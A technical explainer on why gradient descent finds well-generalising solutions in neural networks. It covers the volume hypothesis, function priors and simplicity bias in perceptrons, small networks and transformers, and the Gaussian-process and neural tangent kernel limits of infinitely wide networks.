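# Which minima gradient descent reaches from random starting weights, and how the initialisation prior shapes the outcome

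## Weights, functions and the chance of reaching each solution

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Changing the weights can change the network's label for the same photograph from "frog" to "truck". Training searches for weights that give the right answers on a collection of examples, the training set. Most modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have far more weights than they need to fit the training set. An enormous number of weight settings can fit the same examples, but some of them label unseen photographs well while others do no better than chance. Training tends to find settings that work well on new data, and researchers disagree about why.

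One explanation for why training finds good solutions is that they fill most of the space of weight settings that fit the training data, so training from randomly drawn weights usually leads to one. The competing explanation is that the training algorithm is itself biased towards good solutions. Distinguishing the two requires careful definitions, because "the chance of reaching a solution" can refer to at least two quantities.

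### How training works

The training loss measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct ones, averaged over the training set. It helps to picture the loss as the height of a landscape that has one horizontal direction for every weight. A minimum is a point in this landscape with no lower ground right next to it. Gradient descent moves the weights downhill towards one. From a starting setting θ₀ it repeats the update

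θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η ∇L(θ_{t−1}),

where θ stands for the whole list of weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient (the direction of steepest ascent) and η for the step size. The rule uses only the local slope, so the place where training ends depends on where it begins. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) counts this sensitivity to the start among the good reasons why classical numerical optimisation usually discourages the method.

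Computing the exact gradient means passing the whole training set through the network at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient from one randomly chosen example or a small random batch, so each step takes little computation but is slightly erratic.

The starting weights come from the initialisation prior, a probability distribution that is usually normal or uniform and independent for each weight. They have to be random because units in a layer that started with identical weights would receive the same gradient at every step and stay identical; the textbook chapter *Numerical Stability and Initialization* gives the proof. The seed, a single number, fixes both the starting weights and the order of the batches, and a new seed almost always leads to different final weights.

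### The random-label experiment

An interpolating network is one that fits every training example. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that such a network can still classify new images well. The classical statistical advice to distrust a perfect fit, because it usually means the model has absorbed noise, therefore carries over poorly to deep learning. Zhang and colleagues trained a small image network with 1,649,402 weights, about 33 per training image, on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR10, which fall into ten classes. With correct labels and the usual measures against overfitting switched off, the network correctly labelled every training image and 85.75% of the test images. They then replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained again with the same SGD settings. Training accuracy again reached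 100%, but test accuracy was 9.78%, about what blind guessing gives with ten classes.

The standard theory explains success on new data by limits on what a learner can fit. If a network could represent only a modest set of functions, a good fit to the training data would be unlikely to be a fluke. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) that limiting the set to functions SGD can reach does not rescue this account, because the random labels would then have produced a high training error, and they did not. They regard the puzzle as still open. They know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of an individual solution to its performance on new data, although newer explanations appeal to a preference for "simple" solutions.

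A theorem from Zhang and colleagues gives a sense of how many solutions exist. A two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any desired outputs on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The CIFAR10 images, cropped as in the experiment to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, have d = 2,352, so 122,352 weights suffice for any labelling of all 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The network in the experiment had more than thirteen times as many. For each of the 10^10,000 ways to label the test images, some two-layer network with 122,352 weights fits the training images perfectly and labels the test images that way. Nearly all of these solutions are useless, and ordinary SGD gives no sign of them, but they are easy to produce on purpose. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used SGD to fit 11 training points with a loss altered to make the network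 fail on five test points.

### Three probabilities

Some functions correspond to far more weight settings than others, but counting labellings treats every function as equally available. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves the output unchanged. Similarly, if a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output.

The vocabulary for this comes largely from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020). The parameter-function map, M, takes a weight setting θ to the function the network computes with those weights. In the paper's experiments, a "function" is the list of labels a network gives on a fixed set of inputs, so two networks that agree on all of those inputs count as one function, even if they differ on others. Without this coarse definition, almost every training run would yield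 a new function, and it would not be possible to count how often training reaches each one.

Write p(θ) for the density of the initialisation prior. The function prior is

P(f) = ∫ 𝟙{M(θ) = f} p(θ) dθ,

where 𝟙 equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. P(f) is the probability that a freshly initialised, untrained network happens to compute f; for common architectures it leans heavily towards simple functions. Now call the training set S, and let P(S) be the total of P(f) over all functions that fit S. The posterior is

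P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise.

The B stands for Bayes, since this is Bayes' rule for data without noise. It gives zero probability to any function that makes a mistake on the training data and keeps the relative probabilities of the remaining functions the same as in the prior.

Neither formula involves an optimiser. For that Mingard and colleagues define the optimiser probability,

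P_OPT(f|S) = ∫∫ 𝟙{M(θ_end) = f} T(θ_end | θ_start, S) p(θ_start) dθ_start dθ_end,

where T gives the probability that training from θ_start stops at θ_end. Their training stops after the first pass through the data that leaves no errors, and they discard runs that never get that far. If gradient descent uses the whole training set at every step, T contains no randomness, and P_OPT(f|S) is simply the prior probability of f's basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training ends at f. Under SGD one start can lead to several ends, so the basin has blurred edges.

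The posterior may seem remote from anything a computer does, but a very crude procedure draws from it. Guess and check draws weights from the prior, tests them on the training set, throws them away if they make an error and tries again until a draw fits. The chance that it stops at draw number t with the function f is

(1 − P(S))^(t−1) × P(f),

which is t − 1 failures followed by f. Summed over all t this comes to P(f)/P(S), the posterior. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, use this equivalence in their proofs, and Chiang and colleagues ran the procedure as an optimiser in its own right. It needs 1/P(S) draws on average, which becomes hopeless as the training set grows. Its virtue is that it has no preference beyond the prior. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) samples fitting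 networks this way because SGD might favour particular parts of the set of solutions.

The volume of a set of weight settings is the probability that the initialisation prior assigns to it. With a uniform prior, this is proportional to ordinary geometric volume. However, no uniform distribution exists over an infinite space. Buzaglo and colleagues explain that the weights the literature calls "uniform" are either Gaussian or uniform within a bounded box.

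### A network with one weight

Suppose a network has a single weight w, with a uniform prior between −1 and 1. The loss is zero for w between −0.9 and −0.8, where the network computes function A, and for w between 0.2 and 0.6, where it computes function B. Between these intervals the loss rises to a single peak at w = 0.1, and outside them it rises towards −1 and 1.

The interval for A is 0.1 long out of a total of 2, so P(A) is 5%. The interval for B is 0.4 long, so P(B) is 20%. P(S) is their sum, 25%. Guess and check therefore takes four draws on average and lands on A with probability 5/25, or 20%. Gradient descent with small steps reaches A with probability 55%, because every start to the left of the peak slides into the interval for A, and those starts cover 1.1 out of 2.

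| | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of the low-loss region | 5% | 20% |
| Chance under guess and check | 20% | 80% |
| Volume of the basin of attraction | 55% | 45% |
| Chance under gradient descent | 55% | 45% |

A low-loss region is a connected set of weight settings whose loss is below some threshold. A's low-loss region covers a tiny part of the range, but its basin of attraction covers more than half. Guess and check depends on the size of the low-loss region and gradient descent on the size of the basin, so the two methods need not agree. They would agree if the peak moved from 0.1 to −0.6 and both intervals stayed the same, because gradient descent would then reach A in exactly 20% of runs. Much of the dispute about volume is in effect about where the peaks lie in real networks.

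The two procedures also differ in where they land within an interval. Guess and check spreads its draws evenly across the interval. Gradient descent reaches A in 55% of runs, and in most of these (45% of all runs) it starts to the right of A and stops at the edge, w = −0.8.

The one-dimensional example is misleading in one respect. Two separate valleys on a line must have a ridge between them, but a space with a million dimensions may offer a way around it. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reports that two groups found in 2018 that curved paths of low loss connect minima that training had reached from different seeds. Solutions that compute different functions may therefore lie in the same low-loss region, so it is often safer to compare the probabilities of functions than those of regions.

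### What the volume hypothesis claims

The volume hypothesis is that networks generalise mainly because well-generalising solutions fill most of the volume of weight space that fits the data. Different authors use the name for claims of quite different strength.

The strongest claim is that training samples the posterior exactly. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, state it for a continuous loss: the density of final weights would be proportional to p(θ) exp(−L(θ)), where p is the prior and L is the loss. They think this is likely false for real networks. Final weights with a different distribution would refute it, and this already happens with a simple quadratic loss. Take two weights with standard normal priors and the loss ½(w₁² + 4w₂²). The posterior variances are 1/2 and 1/5. Gradient descent started from the prior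 and run for one unit of time leaves variances of about 0.14 and 0.0003. With more time, both shrink towards zero, much faster in the steep direction than in the shallow one.

A more cautious version gives up on the inside of each region. Volume decides which low-loss region training ends in, and the optimiser decides where in the region. The wording matters a good deal at this point. If "volume" meant the volume of the basin of attraction, the claim would be true by definition for gradient descent without noise, and it would explain nothing. It can fail only if it concerns the low-loss region itself. Scherlis and Belrose offer a form that one could measure. For two regions A and B with low training loss,

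log(odds of A against B) = log(volume ratio) + log(density ratio),

where the density of a region is the chance that training ends there divided by its volume. The equation is always true; the hypothesis is that the volume term is the larger of the two. In the one-weight network the odds of A against B are 55 to 45, or about 1.2. The volume ratio is 0.25 and the density ratio about 4.9, so density wins and the hypothesis fails. Refuting it for a real network would take the same ingredients, that is, regions of known volume and enough training runs to show that volume does not govern the odds.

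*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) defines the hypothesis as the claim that, among weights with zero training error, those with low test error occupy a large volume. This definition does not refer to the training process. Guess and check tests the claim directly, since the claim is false if most of the networks found this way generalise badly. Experiments so far have given conflicting results. Even if the claim is true, it may not explain why trained networks generalise. Suppose B generalises well in the one-weight network and A generalises badly. Then 80% of the interpolating volume is good, but gradient descent still reaches the bad function more than half the time. Volume explains the success of trained networks only if good solutions occupy most of it and training reaches solutions roughly in proportion to their volume, and evidence for one of these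 conditions is not evidence for the other.

Pakman and colleagues also object in principle that the network and the training set do not determine the volume of "good" solutions, because whether a solution generalises depends on later data. They prefer to start from the network's bias towards simple functions, which is well defined, and treat the volume of good solutions as a consequence.

### The rival explanation

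Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that the prevailing view credits the optimiser with good generalisation. Implicit bias is the training algorithm's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) starts from the premise that many solutions fit the training data and most of them generalise badly, yet gradient methods seem to tend towards those that generalise well. This contradicts the volume hypothesis if "most" means most of the volume, but the two can both be right if it means most of the functions, as with the 10^10,000 labellings of CIFAR10's test images.

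Linear regression is the clearest case of implicit bias, because gradient descent ends at the fitting solution closest to its start. Suppose a model has two weights and a single training example that requires w₁ + w₂ = 2, so that every point on a line fits. The gradient is the same for both weights, so training changes them by equal amounts. It ends at (1, 1) if it starts from (0, 0), and at (1.5, 0.5) if it starts from (1, 0). Starting at zero therefore gives the smallest weights that fit, but Zhang and colleagues found that small weights are a poor guide to generalisation. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a preprocessing step raised the size of the smallest solution from about 220 to 390 and halved the test error.

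Even in this case, a preference for nearby solutions and sampling by volume predict the same outcome if the two starting weights come from independent normal distributions of equal spread. The sum and difference of the weights are then statistically independent. Guess and check accepts any draw whose sum is close enough to 2, so it doesn't change the distribution of the difference. Gradient descent doesn't change it either. Both procedures therefore produce the same distribution over solutions, up to the tolerance.

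There is no such guarantee for networks with non-linear units, so Mingard and colleagues compute P_OPT(f|S) and P_B(f|S) for the same functions and compare them. A large discrepancy would mean that SGD adds an important bias. Broad agreement across architectures, datasets and optimisers would mean that most of the bias comes from the function prior. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) ran an earlier, looser test in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, training one network with 11 gradient methods and two gradient-free methods. All 13 generalised far better than a linear model, which Huang and colleagues attributed in large part to the shape of the loss landscape. However, similar test accuracy is weaker evidence than similar probabilities for each function, because networks trained with different optimisers can make the same number of errors on entirely different images.

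## Sampling untrained networks

One can estimate a small network's function prior P(f) directly by repeatedly drawing random weights and recording the function the untrained network computes. Some functions come up vastly more often than others. If all of them came up equally often, volume could not explain generalisation, because the functions that fit a training set but generalise poorly far outnumber those that generalise well.

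### A perceptron worked by hand

A perceptron is the simplest neural network. It multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. The perceptron here has no threshold or bias term, a constant that many perceptrons add to the sum. Its input is a string of n binary digits, so there are 2^n possible inputs. Let t be the number of these inputs on which it outputs 1.

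Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved that every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has the same probability, 2^−n. The proof requires only that flipping the sign of any weight leaves the initialisation prior unchanged. Normal distributions and uniform distributions on a box both meet this condition if they are centred on zero.

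With n = 2, the sums for the four inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0, w₂, w₁ and w₁ + w₂. Suppose w₁ is larger than w₂ in absolute size. Then the signs of the weights settle all the outputs:

| w₁ | w₂ | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| + | − | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| − | + | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| − | − | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If w₂ is the larger weight in magnitude, the sign pattern (+, −) gives t = 1 and (−, +) gives t = 2. Whichever weight is larger, the four sign patterns each have probability 1/4 and produce four different values of t.

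The same reasoning works for any n. With the absolute sizes of the weights fixed, let N be the set of positions with negative weights. For an input x, let Y be the set of positions where x has a 1 and the weight is positive, or x has a 0 and the weight is negative. The perceptron's sum is the total absolute weight in Y minus the total absolute weight in N. As x runs through all the inputs, Y runs through all the sets of positions, so t is the number of sets heavier than N. Each choice of N has a different rank when the 2^n sets are ordered from heaviest to lightest, so each gives a different t.

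Although each t is equally likely, individual functions have very unequal probabilities. For n = 2, only the constant function 0 has t = 0, so its probability is 1/4. Two functions have t = 1, and each has probability 1/8 if the two weights follow the same distribution. For general n, the constant function has probability 2^−n, and the n functions with a single 1 average 2^−n/n each. For each t at which functions have about as many 1s as 0s, the same total of 2^−n is divided among many more functions.

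The effect is mild for two inputs and enormous for seven. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) ways to label these with zeros and ones. Labelling them by coin tosses would give between 53 and 75 ones about 95% of the time, and all zeros once in 3 × 10^38 attempts on average. The random perceptron gives all zeros once in 128 attempts.

Functions with few 1s also have short logical formulas. By a bound in the same paper, a function of seven inputs with three 1s needs fewer than 42 connectives such as "and" and "or". However, the share of 1s is a crude measure of simplicity, because a function that copies one of its inputs is about as simple as a function can be, yet it outputs 1 half the time. When Mingard, Skalse and colleagues sampled the seven-input perceptron with normally distributed weights, the seven most frequent functions with t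 = 64 were the ones that copy a single input. This preference among functions with the same t was weaker with uniform weights, even though the distribution of t is the same for both.

The preference for constant functions also depends on how the inputs are encoded. If the digits are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, opposite inputs always receive opposite outputs, so t is always half of 2^n and the preference disappears. Adding hidden layers or a sufficiently variable threshold restores it. The 2019 paper treats the disappearance as a special case caused by symmetry, and it was the only exception in the paper's experiments.

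### Counting functions in a deeper network

A perceptron can compute only a small fraction of all Boolean functions, which map binary strings to a single 0 or 1. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) sampled a network that can compute almost all of them. It has seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs each, one binary output and about 2,000 weights. A ReLU passes positive sums on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network had to be small because counting how often each function appears works only if the same function turns up more than once.

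They drew between 10^7 and 10^10 weight settings from normal and uniform distributions of several widths and ranked the functions by frequency. The choice of distribution made little difference. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank:

P(rank r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89 r).

The formula, which has no adjustable constants, gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1% and the rarest about 3 × 10^−41, a range of about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of this range is extrapolated, since even 10^10 draws cannot measure probabilities much below 10^−10. The smallest measured frequencies are also unreliable. A function that appears once in 10^8 draws has an estimated probability of 10^−8, but its true probability may be far lower, so Valle Pérez and colleagues left such functions out of their plots.

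To measure simplicity, the researchers wrote each function as a string of 128 digits, its outputs in a fixed order, and computed the string's Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure from data compression. The algorithm builds a dictionary of the distinct patterns in the string. The complexity is the number of patterns, averaged over a forward and a backward reading, times log₂ 128 = 7. The two constant strings are assigned a complexity of 7. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. They were also simple by other measures, including the length of the shortest logical formula the researchers could find and the sensitivity of the output to changes in the input.

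The method does not scale to image classifiers, where practically every draw gives a new function. For a four-layer convolutional network, Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore took the labellings that 250 random weight settings gave to 1,000 CIFAR10 images. They calculated the probability of each labelling with the Gaussian-process approximation for very wide networks. More probable labellings again tended to be simpler, as measured by the critical sample ratio, the share of inputs that have a close neighbour with a different label.

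### Why likely functions must be simple

Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this pattern because of an inequality that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for input-output maps in general:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) is the description length of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network and on how description length is measured, but not on f. In the ideal version, K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs f.

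The inequality follows from a coding argument. Given a description of the network and its initialisation prior, one can in principle compute the probability of every function and assign shorter code words to likelier ones, using about log₂(1/P(f)) bits for f. The description and the code word together identify f, so K(f) can exceed log₂(1/P(f)) by at most a constant. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + constant), which means that complex functions must have low probability.

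The argument works only if the network is much easier to describe than the functions it computes. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that this holds for common architectures, since a typical Boolean function of n inputs takes about 2^n bits to describe, whereas the description of the network grows only logarithmically with n. The argument also requires many possible functions, far more weight settings than functions, and a non-linear map from weights to functions.

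Their remaining condition is that the network rarely produces functions that have short programs but look complex to a compression algorithm. This condition is needed because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. Doing so would require a general method for determining which programs eventually stop, and no such method exists. Experiments therefore use substitutes such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, which can be badly wrong. For example, a short program can generate the digits of π, but a compression algorithm finds no pattern in them. Valle Pérez and colleagues call this the least understood of the conditions.

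The inequality cannot establish that a network has any bias, because it would also hold for a network that computed all 2^128 functions with equal probability. The perceptron theorem does establish a bias, but for a much smaller class of networks. The inequality also gives only an upper limit, and a simple function's probability can be far below it. In the 2023 preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues give an example with five inputs, the function whose outputs are 1001 repeated eight times. It outputs 1 exactly when its last two inputs are equal. Despite this short rule, the function did not appear in 10^8 random draws.

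### Turning the bias down

To test whether the bias towards simplicity causes good generalisation, researchers have to change the bias, because a correlation between probability and simplicity does not show causation. However, rescaling the weights of a ReLU network barely changes its prior. Without threshold terms, doubling all the weights multiplies the output by a positive number and leaves every label the same. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using tanh units, which squash their sums into the range between −1 and 1.

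Deep tanh networks have two regimes, depending on σ_w, the scale of the random weights. In the ordered regime, at small σ_w, the signals from different inputs become more alike from layer to layer. In the chaotic regime, at large σ_w, the signals from even very similar inputs drift apart until their labels are almost unrelated. The 2023 preprint analyses the extreme case, in which width, depth and σ_w all go to infinity. Every labelling of m inputs then has the same probability, 2^−m, so the network has no preference for simple functions.

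The experiments used a network with seven inputs and ten hidden layers of 40 units. At σ_w = 1 its prior resembled that of a ReLU network. At σ_w = 8, well into the chaotic regime, the preference for simple functions was weaker but still looked enormous, with the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. To see why even this was not enough, one has to count functions as well as weigh them. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each falls as 2^(−αK), the total probability of all functions with complexity K is proportional to

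2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

With α = 1, the lower probability of each complex function is cancelled by the larger number of such functions, so every level of complexity is equally likely. With α = 0.8, functions that are 100 bits more complex are each 2^80 times less likely, but there are 2^100 times as many of them, so a random draw is about a million times more likely to produce one of them. In the samples, the distribution over K was nearly flat at σ_w = 1 and heavily weighted towards complex functions at σ_w = 8.

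Mingard, Rees and colleagues then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starts for each target function, and tested them on the other 64. They used a variant of SGD that trains more often on the examples the network gets wrong, and stopped when the network made no training errors. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit 64 labels, and picking one at random gives the right answer on half the test inputs, on average. On simple targets, the σ_w = 8 network made significantly more errors than the σ_w = 1 network. It usually learned functions more complex than the target, while the σ_w = 1 network usually learned simpler ones. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex targets.

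In another test, with 100 training inputs, the complexities of the two networks' solutions hardly overlapped. Among 10^4 solutions, all those from the σ_w = 1 network had a complexity of about 70 or less, and all those from the σ_w = 8 network had a complexity of about 70 or more.

Changing σ_w also changes where training starts, so some of the difference could come from the optimiser. To check this, the researchers predicted the complexity of the trained networks without using training runs. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m, or roughly 0.1% for ε = 10% and m = 64. They averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions at each level of complexity and multiplied the average by the prior probability of that level. The predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks at both values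 of σ_w and for several training set sizes. This is good evidence that the prior accounts for much of the difference, but the comparison groups functions by complexity, so it would not detect an optimiser that favours some functions over others of equal complexity.

The evidence from images is less direct. Fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST or 5,000 CIFAR10 images generalised worse as σ_w or the number of layers increased. Untrained networks with a larger σ_w also produced more complex labellings of MNIST images. These networks are too large for the calculation that links the prior to the outcome of training, so Mingard, Rees and colleagues rely on the similarity to the small network.

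### Depth and activation functions

Extra layers made the tanh networks worse by driving them deeper into chaos. In ReLU networks, depth has the opposite effect on the prior. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that in infinitely wide ReLU networks without threshold terms, an additional layer never makes the expected balance between 0s and 1s more even, and usually makes it less even. With very many layers, almost all the probability goes to the two constant functions. In the finite networks of Valle Pérez and colleagues, going from a perceptron to two hidden layers brought in more complex functions, but once the networks could compute nearly every function, further layers similarly shifted the distribution back towards simple ones.

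Part of this preference can be described as low sensitivity to input changes, without any compression algorithm. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd used Gaussian processes to study random fully connected networks on binary inputs. According to the 2023 preprint's summary, the functions these networks compute are on average much less sensitive to input changes than functions chosen at random.

The activation function, the rule that turns a unit's sum into its output, matters at least as much as depth. Teney and colleagues studied untrained networks in *Neural Redshift* (2024) and, according to Pakman and colleagues, found that the overwhelming majority of weight settings give functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low. The choice of activation function can strengthen or weaken this preference. A follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), concludes that the bias of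 modern networks depends on particular design choices, above all the activation function, and that it works well on average but may limit networks on some tasks. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work in which specially designed activation functions produced a bias towards complex functions. Random weights therefore favour simple functions only when the architecture and weight scale are suitable.

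### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have a strong bias of this kind. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) describes it in terms of sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at a string is the number of digits that would each change the output if flipped on their own. Flipping any digit of any string changes the output of PARITY, which is 1 if the number of 1s is even. MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if there are more 1s than 0s, is sensitive only at strings where the two counts are nearly equal.

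They proved that a random transformer with L layers and width D almost surely has at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of length N with zero sensitivity, once N is large enough. A Boolean function chosen by coin tosses has one such string on average, and with a probability of about 37% it has none. The proof rests on the way attention works. Each position takes a weighted average over the whole string, so one digit out of N typically shifts the result by something like 1/N. A later normalisation step can magnify the shift, but only a tiny volume of weight settings magnifies it enough to matter.

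A function without enough insensitive strings therefore has probability zero under the prior once the strings are long enough. Examples include PARITY and FIRST, which copies the first digit, so flipping that digit always changes the output. The theorem requires the transformer to separate 1s from 0s by a fixed margin at every length, and it concerns very long strings. For D = 65 and L = 2 the formula gives N^11, which cannot apply at N = 50 because 50^11 is more than the number of 50-digit binary strings. In the experiments, transformers did learn FIRST reliably at moderate lengths. They also learned MAJORITY, but failed on PARITY. The sensitivities of untrained transformers were heavily skewed towards zero under all four initialisation schemes that Kövér and colleagues tried, and the skew persisted after training.

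*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that transformers favour simple functions more strongly than LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one step at a time. *Sometimes less is more* reports that another group used this bias to construct noisy datasets that transformers fail to learn from.

### Which targets a simple prior helps with

A preference for simple functions helps only if the target is simple too. The "no free lunch" theorems show that every learner gets half of the unseen inputs wrong on average over all 2^128 possible targets. A network that beats chance on simple targets must therefore do worse than chance on others, although the shortfall on each can be tiny because complex targets far outnumber simple ones. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their network on truly random targets, it did no better than guessing, and sometimes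 worse. The 2023 preprint reports worse-than-chance results on parity.

Explaining why networks succeed on real data therefore requires a second premise, that real data are simple. As some support for this, the preprint cites an estimate that MNIST images, with 784 pixels each, vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, and CIFAR10 images, with 3,072 values each, along about 35. But the data must be simple in the sense that the network favours, and a short description does not guarantee that. Copying the first digit of a string has a very short description but probability zero in long-string transformers. Checking whether two digits are equal is also very short to describe, but it never appeared in 10^8 draws from a small network.

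Sampling also gives the most information about common functions, which matter least for training. There are 2^64 ways to assign binary labels to 64 training inputs, and because their probabilities add up to one, at most 10^10 of these labellings can have a probability above 10^−10. For almost any labelling, even 10^10 random networks would therefore probably not include one that fits. Conclusions about the posterior then assume that the pattern among common functions also holds for functions much too rare to appear in the sample.

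Finally, P(f) does not determine where gradient descent goes, as the one-weight network showed. To apply their sampling results to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that SGD samples the zero-error region nearly uniformly, which they tested only on the small Boolean network. They also noticed that in networks trained on images, the final weights had about a tenth of the variance they had assumed for the prior, which may count against the assumption. They suggest that SGD may favour good solutions more strongly than the prior alone would.

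## Exact results for infinitely wide networks

For infinitely wide networks that output a real number and train on squared error, exact formulas give the function prior, the posterior and the distribution of solutions that gradient descent reaches from random starts. One can therefore compare P_B(f|S) with P_OPT(f|S) directly, without sampling. A "function" here is a set of real-valued outputs, so probability densities replace the probabilities of whole labellings.

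### Why a wide random network is a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Its mean and kernel determine it completely. The mean is zero at every input for the untrained networks here, and the kernel K(x, x′) is the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. (In the previous section K stood for description length.) When the covariance is large compared with the variances, a high value at x makes a high value at x′ likely.

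Radford Neal discovered in the 1990s that a random network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as the layer widens. With N hidden units the output is

f(x) = b + Σ_j v_j φ(w_j · x + b_j),

where φ is the activation function and j runs over the units. Each unit adds one random term, and the terms are independent and have the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, the sum of a great many such terms is close to normal. The theorem also covers the outputs at several inputs jointly, which is all that the definition of a Gaussian process requires. The outgoing weights v_j must have variance σ_w²/N, because the variance of the output would otherwise grow without limit as units were added.

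Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the argument to deep networks one layer at a time. If d is the number of values in an input and σ_b² the variance of the threshold terms, the kernel starts as

K⁰(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x · x′)/d,

and each hidden layer updates it to

K^l(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(u′)].

Here E is the average over a pair (u, u′) of zero-mean normal variables whose variances and covariance come from K^(l−1). Each step therefore needs only three numbers from the layer below. The kernel after the last hidden layer, written K from here on, is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel.

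In a ReLU network without threshold terms and with σ_w² = 2, two perpendicular inputs scaled so that K⁰(x, x) = K⁰(x′, x′) = 1 start with covariance K⁰(x, x′) = 0. A ReLU halves the mean square of a zero-mean normal variable and the factor of 2 restores it, so the variance stays at 1 in every layer. The mean of a standard normal variable after a ReLU is 1/√(2π), so one hidden layer raises the covariance from 0 to 2 × 1/(2π), or about 0.32. A second layer raises it to 0.49. Outputs at perpendicular inputs become more alike with depth, in line with the drift towards constant functions in deep ReLU networks.

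The layer-by-layer argument sends the width of the first layer to infinity, then that of the second, and so on. In a real network all layers are finite, so the signals entering the second layer are only approximately normal, and the errors could in principle change the limit. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved that they do not, even if the layers widen together at different rates. Their proof requires an activation function that satisfies |φ(u)| ≤ c + m|u| for some constants c and m, which ReLUs do but an exponential does not. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) covers architectures that use the same weights in several places, such as convolutional networks.

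Conditioning a Gaussian process on known values is a standard calculation. Let X be the list of training inputs, y the list of their correct outputs, and K(X, X) the matrix of covariances between all pairs of training inputs. The posterior at a new input x is normal, with

mean K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y,

variance K(x, x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, x).

Guess and check would produce the same distribution as the formula if its tolerance shrank to zero, but the formula needs only one matrix inversion. The computation needed for the inversion grows with the cube of the number of training examples. According to *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (Juengermann, Laasri and Merkle, 2022), common methods handle a few thousand examples, although parallel hardware has raised this to a million.

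For finite networks the posterior has no such formula, but a slow, reliable sampling method can approximate it. Matthews and colleagues did this on six datasets and found close agreement with the Gaussian process on five. The networks and datasets were small because sampling takes so much computation.

### How training moves the function

Suppose gradient descent takes very small steps on the loss L = ½ Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)². Each error on the training set moves the weights, and the moving weights change the output at every other input as well. By the chain rule, the output at x changes at the rate

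df_t(x)/dt = −Θ(x, X)(f_t(X) − y), where Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced Θ under that name, usually shortened to NTK. If Θ(x, x′) is large, a weight change that corrects the output at x′ also moves the output at x a long way.

In an ordinary network, Θ depends on the weights, so it differs between seeds and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that at infinite width Θ is the same for every random start and stays constant during training. Each weight moves only a vanishing distance because so many weights together produce the required change in the output. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) measured how much the weights changed in ReLU networks with three hidden layers of n units each, trained on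 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps. As n grew, the relative change in the weights shrank in proportion to 1/√n in the first and last layers and 1/n in the middle layers.

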